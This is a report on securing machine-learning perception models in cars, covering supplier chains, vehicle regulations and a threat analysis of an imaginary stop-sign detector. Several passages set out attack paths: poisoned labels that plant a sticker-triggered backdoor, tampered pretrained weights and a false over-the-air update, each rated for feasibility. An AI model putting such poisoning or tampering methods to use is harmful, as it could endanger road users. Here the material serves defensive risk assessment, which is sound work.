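# Securing machine-learning models in vehicles, from supplier data to over-the-air updates

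## What a learned vehicle component is and who makes it

Driver assistance in a modern car depends on software that turns camera and radar readings into a description of the road, including its lanes and signs. Programmers once wrote all the rules for this software by hand. They now use machine learning for much of it, collecting many examples from which an algorithm derives the rules. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automotive Perception Software Development* that the car industry's traditional ways of specifying and testing software no longer work for software developed this way.

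A learned component is a part of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. The model is a long calculation with a fixed layout. A camera image goes in as numbers, the calculation multiplies and adds them in many layers, and a result comes out, such as "stop sign, upper right". The multipliers are the weights. A model may have millions of them, and they determine its output. Training is the procedure that sets them. The training program runs an example image through the model, compares the output with the correct answer (the label, which usually comes from a person) and computes an error. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

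new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The program goes through the whole dataset this way many times. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and a file of them goes into the car.

### The stop-sign detector and its four companies

Four imaginary companies produce a detector that finds stop signs in images from a car's forward camera. The carmaker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), puts its name on the car and applies for the car's approval. It buys the detector as part of a complete camera system from a Tier-1, a supplier that sells complete systems to OEMs. The Tier-1 sends its recordings to a labelling firm, whose staff mark the signs in them. The labelling firm is a Tier-2, the term for a company that sells parts, software or data to a Tier-1. The Tier-1 also rents storage and computers for training from a cloud provider.

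The technical details come from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI. In the car, ordinary software first evens out the light in each video frame and may reject a frame that is too dark. The model then draws a box around each sign and assigns it a type. Further software tracks the signs from frame to frame, and a decision component determines whether to brake. Because the camera captures many frames of every sign, missing a sign in one frame does little harm, but missing it in several consecutive frames can cause the car to drive through a junction without stopping. A false detection is also dangerous because it can make the car stop for no reason and be hit from behind. The OEM and supplier have to agree on numerical limits for both kinds of error.

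Hawkins's training set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. The images come from German roads but the car is for Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They start training with weights from the perception system of an autonomous truck, which saves computing time. If the supplier in the example bought those weights, a fifth company has helped to shape the detector. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two EU bodies, lists such pre-trained models from third parties among the things that complicate the automotive supply chain.

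### From the first recording to the end of support

The usual division of labour looks like this, though contracts vary.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Cars film roads in the places, weather and light where the detector must work | Tier-1 or Tier-2; sometimes the OEM, through its customers' cars |
| Labelling | Annotators box each sign and choose its type, often by correcting a program's first guess | Labelling firm, on the Tier-1's instructions |
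| Training | Engineers train many candidate models and select one | Tier-1 or Tier-2, on the cloud provider's computers |
| Conversion | Engineers translate the model for the chip in the car, often rounding the weights to save memory | Tier-1 or Tier-2, with the chipmaker's tools |
| Integration | Engineers connect the detector to the camera, the tracking software and the brakes, and test the whole | Tier-1 for the camera system, OEM for the car |
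| Approval | An authority decides whether the vehicle type meets the rules and may go on sale (type approval) | OEM applies, with evidence from its suppliers |
| Sale | Customers take the cars onto roads that the developers may never have filmed | OEM and its dealers |
| Updates | Engineers retrain the model and send it to the cars by radio link, "over the air" | Tier-1 builds the new model, OEM releases it |
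| End of support | Updates stop, and the cars drive on | OEM, within the time its suppliers keep the data and tools |

Rounding a model's weights during conversion makes it slightly different from the model that passed the tests in the cloud. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that Hawkins applies, therefore requires developers to identify the differences between the development computers and the vehicle's computer and to judge whether those differences affect safety.

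Real supply chains can be longer than the imaginary one. Mobileye, an Israeli company, designs chips and software for driver assistance. According to its annual report for 2025, its chips have gone into more than 230 million vehicles, and it currently works with more than 50 carmakers. It sells to them mainly through Tier-1s such as Valeo and ZF. STMicroelectronics makes the chips or has them made. Thousands of outside annotators label the driving recordings, alongside automatic labelling programs. In 2022 Mobileye said it had more than 200 petabytes of driving footage, stored partly on its own machines and partly on Amazon Web Services, where it used up to 500,000 processor cores at a time to process the footage. When a carmaker buys through a Tier-1, two contracts separate it from the company that trained the model, and three separate it from the annotators.

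Information gets lost between carmakers and annotators. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 specialists at six companies and four research institutes, including a carmaker, Tier-1 suppliers and an annotation company. One researcher described carmakers' requirements that never reach the suppliers directly, leaving annotators with incomplete or altered instructions. A machine-learning engineer at a Tier-1 supplier had heard annotators say they could do better work if they knew what it was for. People at different points in the supply chain complained of much the same problem, though interviews like these cannot show how often it occurs.

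Heyn and colleagues spoke to 19 practitioners at five companies in the Swedish car industry and found that the usual purchasing routine fails for learned components. A carmaker buying a bracket can send a drawing to five vendors and take the cheapest offer, but with a learned component neither side can write down in advance what data the model will need or what counts as success. One interviewee on the development side received requirements such as "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No model meets that requirement, and a labelling firm can't work from it. The carmakers in the study had begun to look for partners who could revise the requirements with them as the work went on.

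### Carmakers that train their own models

Some carmakers keep most of the chain in-house. Tesla (2025) tells investors that it trains its neural networks on data from its own vehicles, has its own training cluster in Texas and runs the networks on chips it designed. It also writes almost all of its vehicles' control software and updates it over the air. Samsung, however, is to manufacture some of its chips. Rivian, a smaller American maker of electric cars, is also starting to do more of this work itself. PYMNTS's *Rivian Unveils Custom AI Chip, Reduces Dependence on Nvidia* describes the company's own chip and a "Large Driving Model" trained on real and simulated driving. Ford is also developing its own driver assistance, according to WardsAuto's *Automated driving is staging a comeback with the help of AI*.

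Most manufacturers still buy their driving chips from specialists such as Nvidia, Mobileye or Qualcomm because, as Transport Topics explains, designing their own is difficult and expensive. Joint projects fall between buying a system and developing it in-house. Mercedes-Benz uses an Nvidia platform for automated driving in its CLA model, and *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the two companies have extended their cooperation to the next generation of systems. Volkswagen's software company Cariad and the Tier-1 supplier Bosch completed a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They then ended their partnership, according to *Cariad and Bosch end autonomous driving software partnership* (Vimal, 2026). After such a split, someone must still hold the training data and be able to retrain the model for as long as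 cars on the road depend on it.

Building a model in-house removes handovers where instructions can get lost, but the stages of development remain, along with nearly everything that can go wrong in them. It also makes independent verification harder to arrange. Hawkins has people outside the development team assemble the images for the final verification, so that developers do not choose the images their own model is tested on. A carmaker that buys a model can achieve this separation by running the tests itself, but one that trains its own has to create it between departments that answer to the same management and work to the same launch date.

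### Why a model is hard to inspect

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the car will stop at a stop sign half covered by a branch. In hand-written code, the engineer can find the lines that handle partly hidden signs and compare them with the requirement. The detector has a file of numbers instead, and its "stop sign" output depends on a great many of them, most of which also help it recognise other signs, so there are no equivalent lines to check.

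*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that for most types of AI system, neither inspection nor formal proof can establish that the model meets its safety requirements. This slightly understates what proof can do. Hawkins uses a tool called DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, to find out how much haze the chosen model tolerates, though this covers only one kind of disturbance. For the rest, developers judge a model by its results. In Hawkins's example, they train many different candidates, discard those that fail the requirements on test images, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, all without needing to understand the weights.

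Changes are hard to review for the same reason. When a programmer edits one function, a reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line. But if the labelling firm corrects a thousand speed-limit labels and the supplier retrains the detector, each corrected image affects weights that all 43 classes share. Nearly every number in the file may change, so the reviewer learns nothing from comparing the versions. The new model may well be better at speed limits, but it may also be worse at faded stop signs, even though nobody changed the stop-sign images. To find out, the supplier has to test again across the input space, which is the whole range of road conditions and sensor data the model has to handle, and no test set covers all of that.

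Errors in the data can also be concentrated in a subset that nobody thinks to check. One annotation specialist told Saeeda and colleagues about subsets with systematically wrong labels, such as red cars. A model trained on such data will tend to repeat the mistake for red cars but do well on others, so an average score over all cars can hide the mistake.

The OEM's second obstacle is that suppliers treat their data and development records as trade secrets. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that an OEM can normally see these only at joint reviews on the supplier's premises. So the OEM, which is responsible for the car, often knows less about the model than anyone else who worked on it.

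### Safety, security and one wrong label

Safety work deals with harm from faults and limitations, such as a cracked lens, a programming mistake, or a detector that fails in low sun, while security work deals with harm from an adversary. In a learned component, both kinds of harm can start from the same weakness.

An annotator at the labelling firm might label a stop sign half hidden behind a van as "yield". Saeeda and colleagues list wrong class labels among 18 types of labelling error and trace them to unclear boundaries between classes, tired annotators and weak checking. If somebody had paid the annotator to choose "yield", the image, the label and their effect on the model's weights would be the same. The accidental error is a safety problem, while the deliberate one is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

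One wrong label among 52,000 images will rarely matter, but an attacker can choose which labels to falsify. They might add a small yellow sticker to the stop signs in fifty images and label those signs as speed limits, so that the detector learns to associate the sticker with a speed limit. The detector would then contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. It could still recognise stop signs without the sticker, so a test set with no stickers would not reveal the backdoor.

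Checks that work for accidental errors may therefore miss attacks. If carelessness has made 2% of the labels wrong, an inspector who draws 200 images at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one bad label. If an attacker has falsified fifty of 52,000 images, the same sample has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them, and an inspector who found one might mistake it for an annotator's error. Dede and colleagues point out, however, that the same technical weaknesses underlie intentional and unintentional failures, so work on either tends to help with the other.

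The industry's standards nevertheless treat safety and security separately. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction because of hardware faults or design mistakes. ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot cope with fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements both standards for AI models. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates possible attacks by their impact and feasibility. A supplier that finds the mislabelled stop sign has reason to report it to both its safety and security staff, at least until it knows how the label got there.

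## Establishing who is answerable in law

In most markets, the OEM has to answer to the authorities for a model it buys, even if the supplier has told it little about that model. The labelling firm and the cloud provider answer to their customers and may never deal with an approval authority.

### The cybersecurity approval that only an OEM can hold

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 treaty. The technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its cybersecurity rule, UN Regulation 155, has applied in the EU to new types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the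 British approval authority.

The consolidated text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an OEM to obtain two decisions from an authority. The first is a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes by which the company finds, rates, treats and monitors cyber risks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. The processes must cover development, production and the period after production, which lasts until no vehicle of the type is still running.

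An OEM with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It must identify the type's critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. After approval, the OEM reports the results of its monitoring at least once a year.

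The regulation treats suppliers mainly as something for the OEM to manage. The OEM must show how its management system will handle dependencies on "contracted suppliers, service providers or manufacturer's sub-organizations", and it must identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type. A Tier-1 cannot obtain its own approval, because only vehicle manufacturers can. The Vehicle Certification Agency expects the OEM to pass security requirements down to any supplier that could bring a risk into the vehicle, using contracts and agreements that divide the work. It also warns suppliers that these requirements may differ between manufacturers. A Tier-1 that sells the stop-sign detector to three OEMs may therefore have to meet three sets of requirements.

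The OEM can bind the labelling firm and the cloud provider only if the Tier-1 repeats the OEM's conditions in its own contracts with them. But the authority has to verify that the OEM collected and checked the necessary information "through the supply chain", which covers more than the Tier-1. An OEM probably could not defend itself by arguing that it had never dealt with the annotators.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer or its suppliers to make enough of their confidential know-how available for the authority's checks, and the authority must keep it confidential. If the authority does not receive enough information, it must refuse the approval. A Tier-1 can therefore show its training records to the authority directly. But the clause gives the OEM no right to see those records, so the OEM must negotiate for any access, even though it has to submit the risk assessment that depends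 on them.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every OEM must consider. They include staff who abuse their access to back-end servers, data lost at third-party cloud providers, parts "engineered to enable an attack", and software manipulated before the update process begins. The list does not include training data, labels or weights. Even the entries on servers may not cover the rented machines on which the Tier-1 trains the detector, because those entries concern servers "related to vehicles in the field" and the training machines need not be connected to any vehicle.

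A poisoned model fits the entry on software manipulated before an update, and the OEM must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it would have trouble defending an assessment that left out data poisoning. But an authority could work through the entire threat list without asking how the model was trained.

How much an audit finds also depends on the people and time available. In its own *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, then Italy's transport ministry, set out how it assesses applicants. Auditors score each item 0, 1 or 2. A management system passes if it averages at least 1.7 with no zeros, so up to three items in ten can score 1. If the average is at least 1.4 but below 1.7, again with no zeros, the OEM must make corrections and be audited again.

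The auditors spend at most five days on site for the management system. For a vehicle type, the technical service has three days for its on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. Its cybersecurity expert needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years in a technical service and a course of at least 40 hours on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The ministry does not require experience with machine learning, although outside experts normally help with the tests. An approval on these terms is decent evidence that the OEM has working processes and that the sampled protections exist, but weak evidence about any particular machine-learning model.

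The certificate and the vehicle approval can come from authorities in different countries. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises vehicle-regulation documents, describes a 2026 proposal to require the same authority to issue both. Three industry associations objected in September that this would require companies to get two or three approvals of the same management system.

### The automated-driving regulation

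Other UN rules depend on whether the car assists the driver or drives itself, and the same stop-sign detector could be used in either kind of car. A car that steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises has driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these systems, and the driver remains responsible for the driving. A car that performs the whole driving task in certain conditions has an automated driving system, which the new UN Regulation 185 covers. These systems begin at what engineers call Level 3, where a person may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to.

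The World Forum adopted Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026), as keeper of the 1958 treaty, notified member countries on 30 July that they had six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the wait as roughly a month, which is wrong for the UN Regulation. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, which require a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk.

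Regulation 185 makes the manufacturer responsible for proving that its automated driving system is safe. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties. It must maintain an audited safety management system and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". After sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. An authority can therefore approve a system without requiring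 it to recognise a set number of stop signs.

For learned functions, the clearest condition is that the model stays fixed once it is in the car. Sandhu and colleagues label this a prohibition on self-modifying AI, but in their explanation the framework only "assumes" that the software will not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle. According to a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate and have assessed again before releasing it under UN Regulation 156, the rule on software updates. The stop-sign detector fits this scheme because its weights are frozen before release, whereas a detector that adjusted its own weights in the customer's car would not.

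None of the main duties that Sandhu and colleagues describe is specific to training data or weights. The World Forum's AI group has dealt with these in a separate paper, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The paper includes model training and data management among the sources of risk over a system's life, but it presents practices for managing them only as examples.

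Some governments want to go further. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", which would require companies to show their processes for data, model development and change control. Authorities would then not have to re-approve each model update. In the same month, Japan suggested examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the entire driving task need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a model made a mistake. According to GlobalAutoRegs, both papers are at the discussion stage, as is a British list of requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

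Another British paper from October discusses letting authorities approve an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, as they do tyres and lights, which could change who holds the approval. A supplier could then be audited once, and its customers would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle type. The paper also lists difficulties: some requirements are hard to split between supplier and OEM, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Even if countries agree to this, the supplier of the stop-sign detector would probably still depend on another company's approval, because the detector is only one part of a driving system.

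### The EU AI Act and its exception for vehicles

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes the kind of requirements that Regulation 155 lacks. Developers of high-risk AI systems must examine their training data for errors, gaps and bias. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against threats the Act names, including data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A stop-sign detector that helps to control the brakes would ordinarily count as high-risk, because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval.

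But under Article 2(2), nearly all of these duties do not apply to products covered by certain older EU laws, including the two main laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. For cars, the Act instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements "into account" when it writes new rules under those laws. The duties on data and poisoning can therefore bind an OEM only through future vehicle legislation, in whatever form the Commission chooses.

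The indirect route also leaves out the Act's requirement that the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement would help an OEM whose Tier-1 refuses to open its records. However, it is in a different part of the Act from the technical requirements that the Commission must take into account, so the Commission has no instruction to carry it over into vehicle law.

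In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties and simplify compliance. It did not propose removing cars from the exception. Because the amendments would change Article 2(2), a compliance file should cite the consolidated wording in force on the day of the application.

The exception concerns the car as an approved product. The ordinary rules still apply to the Tier-1's other AI systems, such as any it uses to select job applicants.

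### Compensation when the detector causes harm

Approval lets an OEM sell a car, but it does not protect the company from claims by people the car injures. EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

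If a car with the detector drives through a stop sign and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim against the OEM as maker of the car. If the detector was defective and made the car defective, the cyclist can also claim against the Tier-1 as maker of a component. Each is liable for the full amount, and they settle their shares between themselves. No contract between them can take away the cyclist's claim. The Tier-1 has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the car or from the OEM's instructions, so it has good reason to keep every instruction it received about the data. If the OEM told it to leave out snow scenes, whether the Tier-1 has to pay could depend on having a record of that message.

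The liability of the other companies is less clear. A component can be intangible, but it must be integrated into the product or connected with it. Labels influence the model's weights but are not installed in the car, and under the directive's recitals information as such is not a product. A cloud service that only supplied computing power for training has no connection with the finished car either. The labelling firm and the cloud provider are therefore probably outside the directive, though the courts have not yet considered the question. The Tier-1 may still sue them for breach of contract. A company that sold pre-trained weights is more exposed to liability, since a modified version of its product is in the vehicle.

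Updates extend the OEM's responsibility. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under its control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but an OEM that knows the detector misses faded signs and leaves it unchanged takes a legal risk. It also cannot reduce what it owes the cyclist by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in the car.

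Training records also matter in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a judge can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A defendant must disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so an OEM cannot be made to produce Tier-1 records it does not have. But without those records, it may have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

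### Self-certification and the software ban in the United States

In the United States, the OEM itself certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, instead of obtaining type approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. No federal standard specifies how reliably a car must recognise stop signs, so the OEM's certification does not cover the detector's accuracy or training. The OEM is still responsible if the detector proves dangerous, but usually only after the cars are on the road.

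The United States also had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Alongside Regulation 185, the World Forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries that belong to a separate 1998 treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then has to start its own process for incorporating such a text into national law, and can give written notice if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Its proposed topics include safety management systems and safety cases, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

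The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, is binding and restricts software by origin, regardless of quality. From model year 2027, OEMs may not import or sell passenger cars containing certain software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The ban covers software that enables a car's radio connections and software for automated driving at Level 3 and above. OEMs must file declarations of conformity and keep the supporting records for ten years, so they need reliable information about their suppliers' owners and locations.

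If the stop-sign detector only assists a supervising driver, the automated-driving part of the ban does not apply to it. In a Level 3 car, the detector could come under the ban. The software in the radio unit that receives new versions of the detector belongs to the car's connectivity system, which the ban treats separately. The rule defines the software it covers as application, middleware and system software, without mentioning datasets or weights. The definition also leaves unclear whether a Chinese labelling firm that marks stop signs helps to "develop" such software. An OEM considering such a firm can ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion before signing the contract.

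### Chinese rules on assistance, automation and updates

The vehicle manufacturer is also the applicant in China, which has its own approval system. Since 1 January 2026, new vehicle types have had to meet two mandatory standards, GB 44495 on cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates. These resemble UN Regulations 155 and 156. Like Regulation 155, GB 44495 requires the manufacturer to manage its dependencies on suppliers and service providers. A manufacturer can reuse much of its European work but still needs a separate Chinese approval.

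In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator instructed manufacturers to test driver-assistance functions thoroughly before release and to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them out. If an update removes a safety defect, the manufacturer has to handle it as a recall. In September 2025 the ministry issued a draft mandatory standard for systems that combine steering and speed control, with a planned start in 2027. The filing duty affects a Tier-1's timetable because the OEM can't send the retrained stop-sign detector to Chinese customers until the filing is complete.

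A separate standard, GB 44721:2026, covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the human fails to take over from a Level 3 system, for example, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

Chinese law also affects where a supplier can train a model. Rules on vehicle data from 2021 restrict the export of recordings from exterior cameras that show faces or number plates. A Tier-1 supplier that wants to use such footage may have to hire annotators and rent computers in China, which adds two companies to the supply chain. The rules protect privacy and national security, and complying with them doesn't show that the labels are correct.

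### Who answers for the stop-sign detector

Regulation 155, the Product Liability Directive and the American rules set no specific requirements for the quality of training data or the protection of weights. The AI Act sets requirements for training data and for protection against model poisoning, but cars are largely exempt from it. An OEM therefore has to use a contract to require the Tier-1 to keep the original labels, record each training run or restrict access to the weights. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

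| Regime | Who answers, and to whom | What it demands for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | OEM, to the approval authority | Assess and manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; no mention of training data or weights |
| UN Regulation 171 | OEM, to the approval authority; the driver remains responsible for driving | Meet the requirements for the driver-assistance system that uses the component |
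| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | OEM, to the approval authority | Cover the component in the safety case, keep it from learning in the car and monitor the system after sale |
| EU AI Act | For cars, the Commission must consider the Act's requirements when writing vehicle rules | No direct high-risk duties; the requirements on training data and poisoning can reach OEMs through future vehicle law |
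| EU Product Liability Directive (for products marketed after 9 December 2026) | OEM and component maker, to the injured person in court | Pay for harm from defects, including defective or missing updates; no separate rule on training data or weights |
| US vehicle safety law | OEM, to NHTSA | Certify compliance with existing standards and remedy safety defects; no standard for stop-sign recognition |
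| US connected-vehicle rule | OEM and importers of connectivity hardware, to the Commerce Department | Keep out covered Chinese and Russian software; the definition does not mention datasets or weights |
| Chinese cybersecurity and update rules | Vehicle manufacturer, to the industry ministry and market regulator | Manage supplier risks, test driver assistance and file updates before release |
| Chinese automated-driving standard (new types from July 2027) | Vehicle manufacturer, to the approval authorities | Meet the safety requirements for the Level 3 or 4 system that contains the component |

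## Analysing where an attack or a fault can enter

The threat list in UN Regulation 155 leaves out labels, training data and weights, so the OEM and its suppliers have to work out for themselves how somebody could attack these. They usually do this with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434.

*Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) traces such methods back to EVITA, a project that in 2009 adapted a general standard for evaluating IT security to vehicle electronics. ISO/SAE 21434 followed in 2021. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela et al., 2026) points out that this standard sets the order of the steps but does not prescribe how to find attack paths or evaluate risks. Two competent teams can therefore follow it and reach different results.

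### The steps of a TARA

The analysis begins with the item, the standard's word for the component or group of components that performs a function in the vehicle. The team defines the item's boundary and lists its assets, which are anything of value, such as a component, a file or a message between two parts. For each asset, the team notes which property needs protection: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered it) or availability (it works when needed).

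A damage scenario describes how a road user suffers if an asset loses one of its security properties. A threat scenario describes what could cause that loss, and an attack path is a sequence of deliberate actions that would carry out the threat. The team can start from a threat and work out how somebody would carry it out, or start from known weaknesses and work out what attacks they make possible.

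The standard's own example is a headlamp system, which Marques and colleagues reproduce. The right-hand column applies the same steps to the stop-sign detector.

| Step | Headlamp system | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Headlamps that switch on and off and dip for oncoming cars | Camera, model, tracking software and the decision to brake |
| Asset and property | Message requesting light; integrity | Labels, pretrained weights and released model; integrity |
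| Damage scenario | The lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree | The car drives through a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist |
| Threat scenario | Somebody forges the message | Somebody alters the labels, the weights or an update |
| Attack path | Break into the navigation unit by Bluetooth and send false signals through to the lamp switch | One path for each threat, described below |
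| Impact | Severe | Severe |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low to medium |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 to 4 |

The team rates the impact on safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy separately, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety levels come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard.

Feasibility can be high, medium, low or very low. It can be rated by attack potential, the effort an attacker would need, which depends on time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity (how much access the attacker gets, and for how long) and equipment. A quicker way considers only the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to be. The more remote the attacker can be, the higher the rating.

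The team then looks up the risk value in a matrix. This is the standard's example, as Marques and colleagues give it:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values rank threats but are not probabilities, so a threat rated 4 is not necessarily twice as likely or harmful as one rated 2.

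The last step is risk treatment. A company can avoid a risk by leaving out the part that causes it, reduce it with a safeguard, share it with another company or accept it. Sharing has limited use here. A contract can make the Tier-1 pay for a poisoned model, but the car may still fail to stop, and the OEM still answers to the approval authority.

Marques and colleagues try to replace some of the judgement with data from CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They add a score for an attack's likelihood to a score for the skill it requires, and look up the risk in their own matrix. The forged headlamp message gets a risk rating of 3, compared with 4 in the standard, and an attack that floods the system with messages gets a 2 in both. But their scale gives more points to attacks that need more skill, so a harder attack is rated as more feasible. If the skill scale were reversed,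 the flooding attack would get a 3 and no longer match the standard. Anyone who receives a TARA with calculated ratings should check the formula as well as the inputs.

### Three threats to the stop-sign detector

The three threats below all lead to the same severe damage, so they differ only in feasibility. The ratings are judgements about imaginary companies, and a real team would have to justify each one.

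**Altered labels at the labelling firm.** The attacker pays an annotator, or steals one's login, to plant a backdoor that makes the detector read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The Tier-1 supplier's spot checks and tests miss it, and months later the attacker puts stickers on real signs. An annotator has access for as long as the contract runs and needs no special equipment. However, an attacker who can change labels but not images must find enough images that already contain the sticker.

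**A tampered pretrained model.** An attacker with access to the purchased truck-perception weights adds a backdoor before the Tier-1 supplier copies them. The backdoor has to survive the supplier's own training on images the attacker has never seen, which takes an expert and many trial runs on rented computers. Timing also matters, because the supplier might copy the weights only once.

The attacker breaks into the OEM's servers and sends the cars a false update containing an altered detector. The cars accept only files with the OEM's digital signature, so the attacker must also get the file signed. The OEM in this example keeps its signing key in separate hardware, and two employees have to approve each release.

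| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge needed | Access | Equipment | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | Weeks | Some machine learning | Labelling rules and spot checks | Easy for an insider | Ordinary computer | Medium | 4 |
| Tampered pretrained model | Months | Expert in machine learning | How the Tier-1 will retrain | One short period | Rented training computers | Low | 3 |
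| False update | Months | Several experts | Servers, file format, release procedure | Remote, but two people guard the key | Ordinary computer | Very low | 2 |

On these ratings the labelling firm deserves attention first, which may surprise an OEM whose security staff mostly look after servers. But the order depends on a few assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
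| A second firm labels every stop sign independently, and the Tier-1 examines all disagreements | Altered labels: medium to low | 4 to 3 |
| The Tier-1 downloads the weights from a public site where strangers can upload files | Pretrained model: low to medium | 3 to 4 |
| The update server can use the signing key without human approval | False update: very low to medium | 2 to 4 |
| The detector only shows signs on the dashboard, so the impact is moderate | All three unchanged | Labels 2, pretrained model 2, update 1 |

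The choice of rating method can matter even more. A method that considers only the attack vector gives the false update a high rating because the attacker can work over the internet. Its risk then rises from 2 to 5, although the servers haven't changed. An OEM comparing ratings from two suppliers therefore needs to know which method each used.

The analysis also needs its assumptions in writing. The OEM may never have spoken to the labelling firm, so its "medium" rating is based on what the Tier-1 has said about spot checks. If the Tier-1 changes labelling firms, somebody has to notice that the rating no longer has a basis. According to Czekster, companies are reluctant to share threat models because the models could help attackers and competitors.

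### What a TARA handles badly in a model

The headlamp example can mislead a team that copies it too closely, because all its assets are messages inside the car. The labels and pretrained weights never enter the car in their original form, so a team that lists only what is in the vehicle will find the false update but miss the other two threats.

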